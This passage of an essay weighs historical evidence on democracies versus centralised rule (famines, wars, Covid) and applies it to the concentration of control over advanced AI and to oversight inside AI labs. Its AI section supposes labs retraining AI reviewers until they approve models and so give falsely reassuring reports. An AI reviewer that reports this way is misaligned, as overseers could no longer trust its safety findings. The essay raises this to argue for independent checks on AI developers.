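Some cases fit Sen's claim badly. Bangladesh had an elected government when famine struck in 1974. The official death toll was about 26,000, but some estimates exceed a million. Malawi was a multi-party democracy in 2002, when a food crisis killed at least several hundred people. Demographers also dispute how well India coped in Bihar in 1966–67. Sen's defenders can reply that the Bangladeshi government was already turning authoritarian, or that the death toll in Malawi was too small to count as a major famine. But if they exclude every counterexample, the claim becomes true by definition.

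Sen also recognised a limit. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate meant nearly 4 million more deaths every year than if it had matched China's. Over eight years, that roughly equalled the toll of China's famine. Elections and newspapers seem to be good at stopping sudden, visible disasters and much worse at dealing with slow ones. This matters for AI because a gradual loss of human control might not make headlines the way a hacked power grid would.

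A free press also appears to help economic growth. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt compared several democratic institutions and found that freedom of expression, clean elections and a legislature that can restrain the executive raised long-run income the most.

### Wars that governments choose

A common argument for central command is that it decides faster and more firmly in danger. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam examined wars between states since 1816 and found that democracies won 93% of the wars they started, while dictatorships won 60%. They gave two main reasons. Elected leaders start only wars they will probably win, because they expect to lose office after a defeat and because open debate gives them better information about their chances. Democratic soldiers also seemed to fight better.

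The 93% comes from only fifteen wars, fourteen won and one lost. It also leaves out draws, which Alexander Downes criticised in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). Adding three draws would cut the figure to 78%. When Downes included draws and separated countries that started a war from those that joined it later, he found that democracies were not significantly more likely to win.

He used the Vietnam War to show that elections can push a leader towards a bad war. President Lyndon Johnson escalated in 1965 although he knew the prospects were poor, partly because he feared losing Vietnam would wreck his domestic reforms. Reiter and Stam defended their results, and the dispute remains open.

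Other work suggests the type of autocracy matters here too. Jessica Weeks reported in 2012 that civilian autocracies in which a party could restrain the ruler were no more likely than democracies to start military conflicts, while personalist regimes were more likely to. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after a leader's death, but wars are so rare that their sample could easily have missed such a change.

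The record therefore gives little support to the idea that a single commander makes better decisions about war, but it does not clearly show that democracies do either.

### The pandemic

Covid provides the best case for central command. China closed Wuhan in January 2020 and soon stopped the virus from spreading widely, while the United States and much of Europe suffered repeated waves. Narita and Sudo estimate that an increase in democracy as large as the gap between Mexico and Denmark caused about 350 more reported Covid deaths per million people in 2020, apparently because more democratic countries began with weaker and narrower restrictions, not because they acted later. They warn that some governments may have misreported deaths.

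Their data stop at the end of 2020, so they leave out the period when central command did worst. China kept its policy of eliminating every outbreak until December 2022, then dropped it with little warning. Just before that, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster, and the government had never approved foreign mRNA vaccines for the general population. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2023 that there were 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the next two months. The estimate relies on university obituaries and internet searches, so its range is wide, from 0.7 to 4.4 million. The government had reported roughly 80,000 Covid deaths in hospitals.

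The central estimate is about 1,300 deaths per million people in China. China probably still had fewer deaths per person over the whole pandemic than the United States, so its strict controls may have saved many lives even though they ended badly. But a government did not have to be autocratic to impose central control. New Zealand also closed its borders and eliminated the virus, then vaccinated more than 90% of eligible people before reopening, and it had almost no excess deaths in the first three years of the pandemic.

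The first weeks of the outbreak in Wuhan resemble the famine more closely. Police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, and the government did not confirm until 20 January that it spread between people. The state was slow to learn of the danger, and although it then acted quickly, it was slow to change course afterwards.

The race for a vaccine supports Sah's case for diversification. The US government backed several vaccines that used different technologies, because nobody knew which would work. It did so through a central programme with a single budget, which shows that one authority can diversify. China's leaders could also have approved foreign vaccines as insurance, but they relied on their own.

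### How much carries over to AI

We can infer almost nothing about AI labs from the growth figures. A country's growth rate reflects thousands of decisions, most of them reversible, whereas releasing a superintelligence could be a single irreversible decision. Labs are also tiny compared with states, and their staff can leave. The figures therefore don't show that a lab with one dominant founder will reduce world growth by a percentage point.

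The wider spread of results under personal rule is more relevant, because its cause is not specific to states: when one person decides, nobody else's judgement can offset theirs. In an ordinary country the worst results are terrible, but the rest of the world can limit them. During its famine in 1961, China could buy grain from Canada and Australia. A single actor with worldwide control that made a similar mistake would have no foreign suppliers or competitors to limit the damage, so the record of governments probably understates the danger.

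In other respects, the record may overstate the danger. Most autocracies were poor, and their rulers relied on paper reports from frightened officials, whereas a single holder of advanced AI would probably be better informed. But Martínez could check dictators' figures because American military satellites collected the data and other people could publish it. Under a single holder, the only people able to run such a check might work for the holder.

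Fear of bringing bad news could easily arise in labs as well as governments. A safety researcher who reports that a flagship model is dangerous threatens a launch worth billions of dollars, and colleagues will notice how the lab treats that person. AI reviewers would not fear dismissal, but a lab that kept retraining them until they approved its models would get falsely reassuring reports, as Mao did.

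Formal institutions may not be enough to prevent this. The studies of growth suggest that a ruler who has to work with a party affects growth less, for better or worse, than one who rules alone. Yet Mao had a party with committees, rules and regular meetings, and at Lushan it sided with him against Peng. A lab's board would offer more protection if its members had their own sources of information and did not owe their seats to the chief executive.

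A good controller of advanced AI would also be hard to recognise, as good rulers are, which counts against giving anyone that control because of a good record. If economists cannot tell from decades of data whether most national leaders helped or harmed their countries, a few successful years at a lab would be weak evidence that its leaders could safely control the world.
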